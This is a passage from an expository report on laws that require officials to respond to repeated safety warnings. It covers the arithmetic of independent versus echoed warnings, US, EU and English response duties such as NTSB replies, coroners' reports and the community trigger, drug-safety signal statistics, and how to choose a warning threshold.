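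None of these studies tested officials, who receive fewer and more detailed warnings than the public and can ask questions before they act. But false alarms have contributed to official delays in some historical cases. In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised its army, at considerable expense, against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When signs of an attack appeared again that autumn, the government did not order a large mobilisation until 6 October, the morning of the attack. The earlier false alarm was one of several reasons for the delay.

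Raising the threshold for a warning can reduce false alarms, but officials may then miss more real threats. According to Lim and colleagues, the National Weather Service has issued a smaller share of false tornado warnings since 2012, but it has also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less notice of them. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduce public trust in the service.

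A more promising approach is to state how likely the danger is. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports experiments in which people understood the risk better and trusted the warning more when it gave a probability than when it only outlined the area at risk. Probabilities should help with officials too. If an engineer says that a dam has a one in ten chance of failing this year and it doesn't fail, the warning was not a false alarm. A statute could require such an estimate on the form.

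### Three warnings, or one warning three times

How much repeated warnings should worry an official depends on where they come from. For example, an official might think there is a 1% chance that a dam is unsafe, and an engineer who examines the dam might be five times as likely to send a warning if it is unsafe as if it is sound.

It is easiest to work in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and each independent warning multiplies the odds by five:

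| Independent warnings | Odds that the dam is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | about 5% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | about 20% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | about 56% |

No single warning was strong, yet after the third the official should think the dam more likely unsafe than not.

Now suppose that the second and third engineers never saw the dam and just forwarded the first one's report. They would have done so whether the report was right or wrong, so their letters add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 5%. Many real cases fall in between. If the later engineers had read the first report but also made their own quick check, each of their letters might only double the odds, bringing them to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

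Officials can make two mistakes with repeated warnings. They can judge each warning separately, as the police did with the Southport referrals, and close the file three times because they see only a 5% risk each time. They can also count letters without checking where they came from, and order an expensive review because of several letters that repeat one rumour.

The number of people who sign warnings is a poor guide to how independent the warnings are. The inspector in the dam example wrote all three letters, but she reported something new in each. If ten scientists all relied on one faulty gauge, their warnings would amount to one piece of evidence. A letter that repeats an old request, as the parliamentary fire safety group's letters largely did before Grenfell, adds little information about the danger, although it may be a good reason to ask why nobody has dealt with the original request.

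The number of people who looked and saw nothing wrong also matters. Suppose that ten engineers examine the dam independently, and that each has a 50% chance of sending a warning if it is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is sound. Each warning still multiplies the odds that the dam is unsafe by five, but each engineer who doesn't send one multiplies them by five-ninths. If three engineers send warnings and seven don't, the probability that the dam is unsafe is only about 2%.

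Frequent false alarms further weaken repeated warnings as evidence of danger. If engineers were only 1.2 times likelier to warn about an unsafe dam than a sound one, three independent warnings would raise the probability that a dam was unsafe from 1% to only 1.7%, and an official would be right to give them little weight.

A law that attaches consequences to repeated warnings should require the official to find out whether the warnings are independent of each other and to record the answer. The person giving a warning should not have to do this, because they usually can't see what others have sent.

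### What a legal duty can change

A legal duty to respond works best when officials leave warnings unanswered through inattention, because a deadline brings the warning to someone's attention and makes it harder to ignore. The duty also helps when several offices each assume that another is dealing with the problem, as happened at Southport, because the statute can name the office that must respond. A written finding lets the next official build on earlier work instead of treating a repeated warning as new.

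Disbelief is much harder to legislate against. An official who is sure that a dam is sound can review it on time and sincerely reach the wrong conclusion. A duty to review also doesn't provide money for repairs. Nor does it change political incentives, since voters rarely reward a minister for preventing a disaster but do notice a false alarm. A duty can at most expose these causes. If an official has to write that the repairs are too expensive, a legislator can then dispute the figure or find the money.

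Betts would expect even the useful part of such a law to create problems. He judged that leaders had too little time for some of the usual remedies of his day, and that others created new problems while solving old ones. These remedies included worst-case analysis, merging agencies, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, and rewarding or punishing analysts. He also thought reforms weaken over time. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of his 2007 book of that name, reports similar doubts about centres that bring analysts from different agencies together. These centres can reduce competition between rival analyses, put up new barriers to sharing information and become large bureaucracies.

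A rule requiring officials to respond to repeated warnings could fail in similar ways. Staff might spend their time answering easy letters by the deadline and leave a more difficult danger unaddressed. A manager who knows that a written warning starts the response period might ask engineers to phone instead. After a few years of false alarms, the findings might start to look alike.

But Betts argues only that reform can't eliminate failure, so it could still make failure rarer. The CIA's review calls a "zero defects" standard unrealistic, and it would be odd to hold a response trigger to one. Betts was also writing mainly about surprise attack, in which an enemy hides its plans and can adapt to the defender's procedures. A leaking dam does neither, so a routine inspection is more likely to find the problem. His point about atrophy is harder to answer, because a bored official can neglect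 a dam as easily as an intelligence report. The best protection is probably to have someone outside the office read the findings and be free to say when they have become a formality.

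## How do laws make officials answer a named safety body?

Some laws give an outside expert body the right to a response from a department. Accident investigators and nuclear safety experts have this right in the United States, as do coroners in England and Wales and a board of central bankers and supervisors in the European Union. Only the named body can trigger the deadline for a response, so officials do not have to pick its warnings out from their other mail. Most of these laws follow a "comply or explain" rule, under which the recipient must either follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so. They differ in how specific the response must be and in what happens after a refusal.

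### Transport accidents in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. It cannot change the rules for airlines or railways, so it sends recommendations to the bodies that can. When one goes to the Secretary of Transportation, section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires a formal written response within 90 days. The Secretary must say whether the department will carry out procedures to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. Any acceptance must include a proposed timetable, and any refusal must include detailed reasons. The NTSB must put both the recommendation and the response in a free online database.

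A reply that the department is still considering a recommendation would not fit any of these answers. But a promise to carry out procedures to adopt a recommendation is weaker than a promise to adopt it. The department could propose a rule, consult on it for several years and then drop it, and still have done roughly what it promised.

A refusal ends the exchange, because the NTSB has no right of appeal and nobody else has to look at the reasons. For airlines, however, the Secretary must send Congress an annual report listing the recommendations that the department has accepted but not finished, with an explanation for each missed deadline, and those it refused in the past year. The January 2024 version of the section, in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, also gave the NTSB 90 days to review another of the Secretary's reports and send its comments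 to two congressional committees. Congress repealed that reporting duty in May 2024. If the department breaks a promise about road safety, its discovery now depends largely on somebody noticing it in the database.

Section 1135 does not require anyone to publish the share of replies that arrive on time. The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations, but this figure includes recommendations to companies, states and trade associations, which have no duty to reply under the section. It also includes some recommendations that took many years to adopt. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island after vapour in a fuel tank ignited, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended changes to keep explosive vapour out of aircraft fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, issued its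 final rule in July 2008, more than eleven years later.

### Nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. Its procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* and the next section, is much longer than the NTSB's.

| Step | Time allowed |
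|---|---|
| The Board sends the Secretary a draft recommendation for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| The Board publishes the final version, and the Secretary accepts or rejects all or part of it in writing | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| If the Secretary rejects any part, the Board reaffirms or revises its recommendation | No limit |
| The Secretary makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to six congressional committees | 30 days from the Board's notice |
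| The Secretary sends the Board a plan for carrying out whatever the department accepted | 90 days from publication of the decision, plus 45 more with an explanation to Congress |
| The Secretary completes the plan | One year, or a report to Congress on the delay |

If the Secretary rejects part of a recommendation and uses all the time allowed, these periods total 560 days, or 650 with both extensions, not counting the time the Board takes to reconsider. That is slow for a hazard such as a leaking tank, although the Secretary may start work before the plan is ready.

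The fourth step is the most useful. A Secretary who wants to refuse must do so twice. The second refusal is final, but the Secretary must give reasons for it to the committees that fund and oversee the department. The public can also comment on both the recommendation and the first response, so the Secretary may have to refuse despite published criticism from other engineers.

Even when the Secretary agrees with the Board, he or she must also report to the President and the committees if the budget makes a recommendation impracticable, or if carrying it out would affect the department's ability to meet its annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. The report informs people who could increase the budget.

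A Secretary who misses the one-year limit only has to explain the delay and say when the work will be finished. In May 1994 the Board recommended that the department stabilise plutonium and other dangerous materials left over when weapons production stopped, and finish the most urgent work in two to three years. The department accepted, but much of the work fell behind schedule, so the Board issued another recommendation on the same subject in January 2000.

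If the Board decides that a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it sends the recommendation to the President as well as the Secretary. The Secretary advises the President, who must decide whether to accept it and promptly report the decision and the reasons to the committees. No such duty applied to the terrorism warnings that reached the White House in 2001. Unlike the ordinary procedure, this one sets no deadline for the Secretary's advice or the President's decision. Congress may have assumed that a President would act quickly on such a warning, or it may have been reluctant to set a President a deadline.

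All of this depends on a Board that can make recommendations. According to the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, three members make a quorum, and without a quorum the chairperson can make recommendations only under certain conditions. The President nominates the members, and can therefore reduce the number of warnings by leaving seats empty, without refusing any recommendation.

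### Risks to Europe's financial system

The European Systemic Risk Board looks for dangers that could spread through the EU's financial system, such as a housing bubble. The President of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of the national central banks hold most of the votes. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the Board after the financial crisis and allows it to issue warnings and recommendations to governments, supervisors and EU institutions.

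A warning from the Risk Board describes a risk, and its recipient has no duty to reply. A recommendation proposes a remedy and must include a timeline, and its recipient must tell the European Parliament, the Council of the EU, the European Commission and the Risk Board what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". This duty to comply or explain is harder for the Risk Board to create than a warning is to issue, because a recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, while a warning needs only a simple majority of the members present.

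In 2016 the Risk Board warned eight countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, about risks from their housing markets. In 2019 it sent recommendations to six of them, because the risks remained and it thought those countries had not done enough. The six then had to act or justify not acting. The Risk Board had in effect imposed a stronger duty because the danger persisted, but no rule required it to do so, and it acted almost three years after the warnings.

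The regulation also has the Risk Board judge the explanation. If the Risk Board decides that a recipient has neither followed a recommendation nor adequately justified its inaction, it must inform the recipient, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisors. For a public recommendation, the Parliament may invite the Risk Board's chair to present the decision, and the recipient may ask to take part in the discussion. The regulation sets no fine and gives nobody the power to impose the remedy.

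Publicity would be the main pressure on a reluctant government, but making a warning or recommendation public takes another two-thirds vote. If the vote fails, the recipient may give a poor explanation that voters never see, and outsiders cannot work out how often recipients comply. The voting rules could also make the Risk Board cautious, since a governor who votes to criticise another country's housing policy may face the same criticism next year. But a finance ministry may find it harder to dismiss a recommendation that its own central bank helped to write.

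### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales are judges who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. Since 2013 they have had a duty to write to someone who may be able to prevent further deaths. According to the Chief Coroner's guide *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), the duty arises when the investigation has raised a concern that circumstances will create a risk of other deaths and the coroner believes that someone should take action. The danger need not have caused the death under investigation.

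Coroners describe their concerns but cannot recommend a remedy, so, unlike in the other schemes, the recipient has no proposal to accept or refuse. *The Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013* (2013) give the recipient 56 days to reply, although the coroner can extend the period, even after it has run out. The reply must either detail any action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why no action is proposed. The Chief Coroner, who leads the service, may publish the report and the reply.

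The scheme covers more than officials, since the recipient may be a minister, a hospital or a private business. Recent recipients that failed to reply include the question-and-answer website Quora and the Boomtown music festival. Many recipients will receive only one such report and have no staff who know how to handle it.

Coroners can do very little about a missing or inadequate reply. According to the Chief Coroner, a coroner who chased a missing reply, or asked for more detail after a vague one, would exceed their powers. Coroners are judges, and their role in the matter ends when they send the report. They can still write to the bereaved family to explain, in neutral terms, that the recipient has broken the law, and can copy the letter to the recipient. They can also pass an inadequate reply to a regulator or another body that may find it useful. No other office has the job of following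 up.

### How many recipients reply to coroners?

Official figures suggest that nearly all recipients of coroners' reports now reply. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, according to the Chief Coroner's annual report (2025), and 16 of them (about 2%) still lacked at least one reply when she published it. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*.

Researchers have found much lower rates. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of deaths involving drugs that prevent blood clots, looked at who had received coroners' reports and whether they had answered:

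| Recipients | Reports received | Replies | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS bodies | 118 | 60 (51%) | 38% |
| Government bodies | 17 | 5 (29%) | 18% |
| Professional bodies | 21 | 4 (19%) | 10% |

The last two groups are small, so a few more letters would have changed their percentages a lot. But *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a larger study of mental health that points the same way. In that study, Baker and colleagues (2023) analysed 210 replies to 214 reports on deaths between 2010 and 2020. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, replied to 47% of the reports they received, and local authorities replied to 66%.

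Part of the gap may come from how replies are counted. Researchers usually depend on the replies that the judiciary publishes, and *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* notes that it can be hard to tell a missing reply from an unpublished one. In January 2025 an online tool called the Preventable Deaths Tracker listed 1,520 reports with no published reply, according to Deka Chambers' *Prevention of Future Death Reports* (2025). That total covers many years. The Chief Coroner's much smaller figure covers one year, and her staff first checked with coroners' offices whether a reply had come or an extension was in force. Her figure is better evidence about recent practice, but it includes replies that came very late.

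### Does naming those who don't reply help?

On 31 December 2024, the Chief Coroner published her first list of organisations that had not replied, and she has published a new one every six months since. The deadline for replies had applied since 2008, and the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* had already named organisations that missed it in the edition covering reports up to March 2013. Despite this, non-replies remained a problem for another decade.

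Several organisations sent overdue replies after the first of the new lists appeared. Law firms disagree about how much the policy has achieved and how many organisations were on that list. Mills & Reeve counted 36. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Why we need criminal sanctions for organisations ignoring coroner’s warnings* reported 50. The firm, which represents claimants and is arguing for tougher penalties, described a burst of replies by March 2025 and then 41 organisations on the June 2025 list. It took this as evidence that shaming was not enough.

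The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports with a missing response in December 2024, 12 in June 2025, 9 in December 2025 and 3 in June 2026. The first list covers almost a year and the others cover six months each, so the number per month was roughly level at first and fell later. The figures can change after publication because an organisation comes off the list once it replies, under the publication policy in the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

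The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for coroner policy, appears in seven of the 25 entries on the first list and in none on the three later lists. Embarrassment at being named may well explain this. But the Chief Coroner, with the ministry's help, also sent coroners updated contact details for government departments, so some of the improvement may have come from sending reports to the right address. Nobody has compared named organisations with similar ones that were not named. Still, publishing a list costs almost nothing, and the recent figures are good enough to justify continuing.

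### Why public inquiries have no right to a reply

A coroner who investigates a single death is legally entitled to a reply within eight weeks, but a British public inquiry has no such right, even if it sits for seven years. The Inquiries Act 2005, which governs most large inquiries, lets a minister set up an inquiry and gives it power to demand evidence, but does not require anyone to respond to the inquiry's recommendations. Governments usually do respond, as ministers did to the first phase of the Southport Inquiry, but they choose when and in how much detail.

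Some inquiry chairs have tried to fill the gap themselves. Sir Brian Langstaff, who investigated how the National Health Service gave thousands of patients infected blood, recommended in May 2024 that the government either commit to each of his recommendations within 12 months or explain why not. He also kept the inquiry open after publishing his report so that he could check whether it did. This comply-or-explain arrangement had no legal force and depended on a determined chair and public attention to the scandal.

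In September 2024 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended a legal requirement for the government to keep a public record of recommendations by inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees. The government would record the steps it took in response, give reasons for any refusal, and report to Parliament on the record every year. In February 2025 ministers promised to publish such a record for inquiries that had reported since 2024. They left a wider review of inquiries to consider a legal duty.

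A voluntary record is useful to campaigners and journalists, but a later government can stop updating it. The proposed legal duty would be harder to abandon, and the annual report would give Parliament a regular chance to ask about old promises. The duty would still set no deadline for the first response to a recommendation. The inquiry's emphasis on later progress makes sense, because it had just described a department that replied to a coroner and then failed to finish the work.

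The government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as introduced in September 2025, would require public authorities and officials to be open and truthful with inquiries and inquests, and would make it a crime to seriously mislead the public. People often call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a football ground that killed 97 Liverpool supporters, about which police officers gave false accounts. The bill's duties would help an inquiry find out what happened, but would not oblige a minister to respond to its recommendations.

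### Do these duties only produce polite letters?

Critics object that an official can meet a duty to reply by writing a polite letter and changing nothing. The reply that followed the Lakanal House fire is a well-known example, and the mental health study by Baker and colleagues suggests that it was not unusual. Among the 210 replies they studied, some organisations sent generic answers that did not address the coroner's concerns, others cited existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, and others shifted the blame to another organisation. The study was not designed to measure how common each pattern is. All three kinds of reply would satisfy the 56-day duty if the letter also included a timetable or an explanation.

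In April 2026 the Chief Coroner published a template intended to make replies address the coroner's concerns directly. Recipients do not have to use it (Chief Coroner, *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death*, 2026). It will probably help organisations that want to give a proper answer but don't know how, though organisations that prefer to say little can still do so under its headings.

Poor replies may also lead coroners to send fewer warnings. In deciding whether to write, coroners may consider whether there is any realistic prospect that the recipient will act, including whether it can afford to. Different coroners can reasonably reach opposite conclusions on the same facts. A coroner who has received several empty replies from an underfunded service could decide not to send another report, even though the danger remains.

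The objection is weaker against the American schemes, because it is harder to write an empty reply when the law restricts what a reply may contain. The Secretary of Transportation has to accept or refuse a specific proposal, and an acceptance comes with dates that others can check. The Secretary of Energy has to answer the experts a second time and then produce a plan. Neither procedure guarantees action, as the fuel tank and plutonium cases showed. But in both cases the body that gave the warning could show that the department had not kept an earlier promise, whereas a coroner has to stop after sending the report.

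Even a poor reply has some value as a record, because a family, a journalist or an opposition politician can compare it with what the organisation did. This requires the reply to be public and someone to have time to read it, so it works better for a famous fire than for one death in a care home. An office that could send back evasive replies would do more than additional publicity would. The European Systemic Risk Board already judges whether explanations are adequate, and a body with a similar power over replies to coroners would not need to tell hospitals how to run their wards.

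### From replies to fewer deaths

A high response rate does not show that a scheme saves lives. Suppose 100 hospitals receive reports about the same dangerous practice. Ninety-five reply, 60 promise new training and 40 provide it, but the training does not reduce deaths.

Most of the evidence concerns the first of these numbers. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) set out to review research on coroners' reports about mental health and suicide, and noted that there was little evidence on whether the reports are effective. The NTSB's adoption rate goes further by measuring what recipients did, but adopting a recommendation doesn't necessarily prevent a crash. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board must tell Congress every year how much its work has improved safety. This is the right thing to report, but the Board depends on Congress for its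 budget and so has an incentive to report improvement.

Even when a recipient acts, it is difficult to establish whether the coroner's report was the cause. The regulations allow a reply to a coroner to list any action taken, "whether in response to the report or otherwise". A hospital that had already ordered safer equipment can describe the order in its letter, and a reader may credit the coroner. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* gives the British lender Wonga as a possible example of a wider effect. The Economist wrote that the death of a young man, Kane Sparham-Price, had come to symbolise what was wrong with such lenders, and Wonga collapsed in 2018. But the company was also facing many compensation claims and much stricter regulation, so it is impossible to say how much the inquest contributed.

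The reports also cover only a small part of each problem. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found 219 coroners' reports on deaths involving opioids, a class of drugs that includes morphine and heroin. In a typical year, they covered about 1.2% of all opioid deaths. Even if each report had prevented one similar death, the effect would have been too small to see in national statistics. For a large effect, recipients would need to apply the lessons far beyond the place where the person died.

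A better test would track particular dangers instead of letters. Researchers could compare hospitals that received a report about a certain drug error with similar hospitals that did not, looking at how often the error occurred over the following years. The comparison would be imperfect, because a hospital that has just had a death may become more careful without any report, but it would still provide information about harm, which a count of replies cannot.

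The opioid reports also show a limit of the duty to respond. Their share of all coroners' reports rose from 2.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2022. Each recipient had to answer the coroner about one death, but the regulations didn't require anyone to read the 219 reports together and ask whether the country had a larger problem.

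## How can a law count repeated warnings?

To write a count trigger, a legislature has to decide what counts as a warning, who keeps the total and how high the total must go. A collision near Washington shows how much depends on those choices. On the evening of 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The final accident report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes several counts of close encounters near the airport:

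| Event | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Encounters between aircraft of any kind that software flagged as possibly risky | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |
| Close calls with helicopters in controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

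The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had access to the data behind all four counts but did not routinely add them up. Its staff reviewed the flagged encounters mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near collision. The NTSB describes no rule that required a review of the helicopter route once close encounters reached a certain number. An FAA order required annual reviews of the route charts, but investigators found no evidence of documented annual reviews for the Washington area. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing the route beside the airport, but the FAA did not adopt the proposal.

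Suppose a law had required a review after ten close encounters, counting from October 2021. The closest kind, within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, happened about 2.2 times a month, so the tenth would have come around February 2022, almost three years before the collision. If the law had counted every encounter within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, the tenth would have come on the first day. Many of those encounters were ordinary traffic, because controllers often let pilots keep clear of each other by sight. A threshold that a busy airport reaches on the first day does little to show which airport needs attention.

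A rule that compared airports could have missed the danger. Airliners carry equipment that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots near this airport received such orders 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. But the equipment gives no such orders close to the ground, so the comparison left out the most dangerous part of the route, where the collision happened at about 300 feet.

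In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Price (2026) noted that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of them, and a law that requires officials to act after a set number of close encounters would need both.

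### Three complaints about a neighbour

England and Wales have had a count trigger for anti-social behaviour since October 2014. The term covers conduct that causes harassment, alarm or distress, such as vandalism, threats and constant noise. Under the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014*, once someone has complained, anyone can apply for a case review. The council, the police, the local health body and any social landlords in the scheme then decide whether the case meets the threshold. If they find at least three qualifying complaints about the behaviour, the threshold is met and they must hold the review.

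A complaint qualifies if the person made it within one month of the behaviour and the application follows within six months of the complaint. Suppose a tenant complains about a neighbour's threats on 10 January, 20 March and 5 June, each time within a few days of the threat. She can apply until 9 July. After that the January complaint no longer counts, and she needs another before the authorities have to review her case.

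In the review, the authorities share what they know, discuss what they have done so far and decide together whether they could do more. They must tell the applicant the outcome. They can also make recommendations to public bodies, which must "have regard" to them but need not follow them. A set number of warnings triggers the review, but the section sets no deadline for it.

It also leaves much of the count to local choice. The authorities can set a number other than three, change both time limits and decide which of one person's complaints to count. In *Giving victims a voice*, Newlove (2024), then Victims' Commissioner for England and Wales, gives the threshold in the government's guidance as three reported incidents in six months. Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Anti-social behaviour policy and procedure* requires three separate incidents "from the same complainant". Read literally,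 this means that three households who have each complained once about the same house cannot get a review, although their complaints would usually be better evidence than three from one household.

When there are too few complaints to meet the threshold, the authorities can still grant a review because of the harm the behaviour has caused or could cause, its persistence, or a poor response to earlier complaints. According to *Working towards better outcomes for victims?*, a guide from the victims' charity ASB Help, they may also consider the victim's vulnerability. This discretion is sensible, since two threats against a frightened person living alone may be more urgent than six loud parties. But it gives the decision back to the same officials whose inaction the victim is complaining about.

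### How well does the case review work?

Few victims apply for a case review. *Still living a nightmare* (Murray, Welland and Storry, 2024) reports on a survey and interviews that the Victims' Commissioner's office conducted with victims who volunteered. Of those who had reported the behaviour, only 20% had applied for a review. Many had found out about it through their own research, because the staff they dealt with had not heard of it. The true share is probably lower, since people who answer such a survey tend to have worse problems and be more persistent than most.

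Central Bedfordshire Council's *Statistics* show 32 applications over the three years to 2025, in an area of roughly 300,000 people. Half fell below the threshold. The council reviewed the other 16 and recorded recommendations in each year. Police forces across England and Wales recorded a million incidents of anti-social behaviour in the year to March 2024, so a trigger that depends on an application reaches a very small part of the problem.

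A count also includes only the incidents people report. ASB Help's *The Community Trigger. Where We Are Today* (2019) cites a national survey in which victims or witnesses had reported about 31% of incidents to the police, the council or a landlord. If each incident had that chance of being reported, a household would on average experience nearly ten incidents before making its third complaint.

The reviews also have weaknesses. Murray and colleagues found that many victims were not invited to the meeting and never learned the outcome, and that many who did see an action plan thought it ineffective. The officials who reviewed the response were often the ones who had given it. ASB Help sent freedom of information requests about this to every council in England and Wales, and 230 answered. Newlove reports that 49% of these provided an independent chair, but 74% of that group counted someone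 from their own organisation as independent, so only about one in eight of the councils that answered brought in an outsider.

None of this shows whether cases that reach a review end sooner than similar cases that don't. Comparing victims who have two complaints with victims who have three would be a good start, because the two groups should have much in common apart from the right to a review.

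Parliament has tried to deal with low awareness and poor reviews through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. According to ASB Help's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is now law*, elected police commissioners will have to publicise the case review, and victims who fail to get one or are unhappy with how it went will be able to ask the commissioner's office for a further review. The charity wrote that ministers had not yet set a date for these changes to take effect. During the bill's passage, peers proposed a single statutory threshold to stop councils adding conditions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. ASB Help does not list a national threshold among the changes in the final Act.

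### Three lawsuits over one product

American product safety law counts repeated warnings by counting lawsuits. Congress added section 37 to the *Consumer Product Safety Act* in 1990. It applies when three civil actions over a death or grievous injury allegedly caused by one model of a product end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report them to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). It must also report each further case in that period within 30 days of the settlement or judgment.

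The count obliges only the company to act. Section 37 does not require the CPSC to open an investigation, make a finding or reply when the report arrives. The report gives the agency information it might otherwise never see, since companies often settle such cases in private, and the agency then decides whether to act.

A lawsuit is a much stronger warning than a phone call, because someone has paid to bring it, a lawyer has thought it worth pursuing, and the company has either lost or chosen to pay. Counting lawsuits keeps false alarms down, although a company may settle a weak case to save legal costs. But a lawsuit over a serious injury can take years, and the 30 days don't begin until the third lawsuit ends, so people may keep buying the product long after the first death.

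The fixed periods also create a gap. Each lasts two calendar years, counted from 1 January 1991, so one ended on 31 December 2024 and the next began the following day. A company that settled two cases in December 2024 and two in January 2025 had no duty to report any of them under section 37. If it had settled all four in January, it would have had to report them. A rolling period, which looks back two years from each new settlement, would close this gap with almost no added burden.

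To learn whether the section worked, Congress instructed the CPSC to tell legislators how many settlements and judgments companies had reported, and how many rules and enforcement actions had followed (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). These are the right figures to ask for, but they are hard for anyone else to compile because the Act restricts what the CPSC may disclose from section 37 reports. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether few products were dangerous in a given year or companies failed to report.

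### Comparing reports with a background rate

Drug regulators receive too many reports to review a medicine every time three patients fall ill. Some people who have a heart attack while taking a common painkiller would have had one anyway, and some of their doctors will report it. Regulators therefore look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. They call this pattern a signal, meaning a possible new risk that deserves investigation.

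The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a simple way to find one. It divides all the reports in a database into four groups:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The ratio is then

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, 12 of which mention liver failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 500 of which mention it. Liver failure appears in 3% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the rest, so the PRR is 6.

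Evans, Waller and Davis set out the method in a 2001 paper on British data. They looked for a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers differ from what chance would produce, and 4 is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the example, chi-squared is about 44, so the drug meets all three criteria. These cut-offs became customary, though many regulators now use related statistics.

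A high ratio doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Doctors may prescribe the drug to people who already have liver disease, or may report liver failure more often because a journal has just warned about it. The ratio also doesn't measure how common the reaction is, because nobody knows how many patients took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. When Evans and colleagues applied their cut-offs to 15 newly marketed drugs, they found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation.

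The law imposes duties at the next stage, when people judge the statistics. In the European Union, once staff have checked that a signal is worth pursuing, a designated assessor generally has 30 days to decide whether to confirm it. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee must then analyse and prioritise confirmed signals on a timescale that fits their seriousness. In the United States, a 2007 law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to screen its database regularly and publish a list of potential signals every quarter. Neither system requires anyone to restrict a drug just because its PRR has passed 2.

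In a 2022 *BMJ* paper, Dhodapkar and colleagues followed the roughly 600 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved about two-thirds of them, and nearly four in five of those led to regulatory action, almost always a change to the drug's label. That rate is high for any warning system, but FDA staff had already discarded the patterns they thought unimportant before publishing the list. A label change is also a modest step, which an agency may take as a precaution when the evidence is weak. These results suggest that a statistical count works well as a first filter when trained people must examine what passes through it and publish the result.

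### How many warnings should it take?

The number three appears in all these schemes, mostly by custom. An invented example shows what the choice involves. A safety office is responsible for 10,000 sites, of which 20 are dangerous. A safe site draws an average of 0.5 complaints in six months and a dangerous one draws 3. Complaints arrive at random and independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k complaints at a site with an average of m is

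P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

For a safe site the chances of no complaints, one and two are 60.7%, 30.3% and 7.6%, which leaves 1.4% for three or more. For a dangerous site they are 5.0%, 14.9% and 22.4%, which leaves 57.7%. Multiplying by 9,980 safe sites and 20 dangerous ones gives the expected results for each threshold:

| Complaints needed for a review | Safe sites reviewed | Dangerous sites reviewed | Dangerous sites missed |
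|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,927 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | 900 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 144 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 13 |

With a threshold of three warnings, the office reviews about 155 sites and finds one dangerous site in every 13 or 14 reviews. If the threshold is two, it finds four or five more dangerous sites but must do about 760 more reviews, or about 170 for each extra dangerous site.

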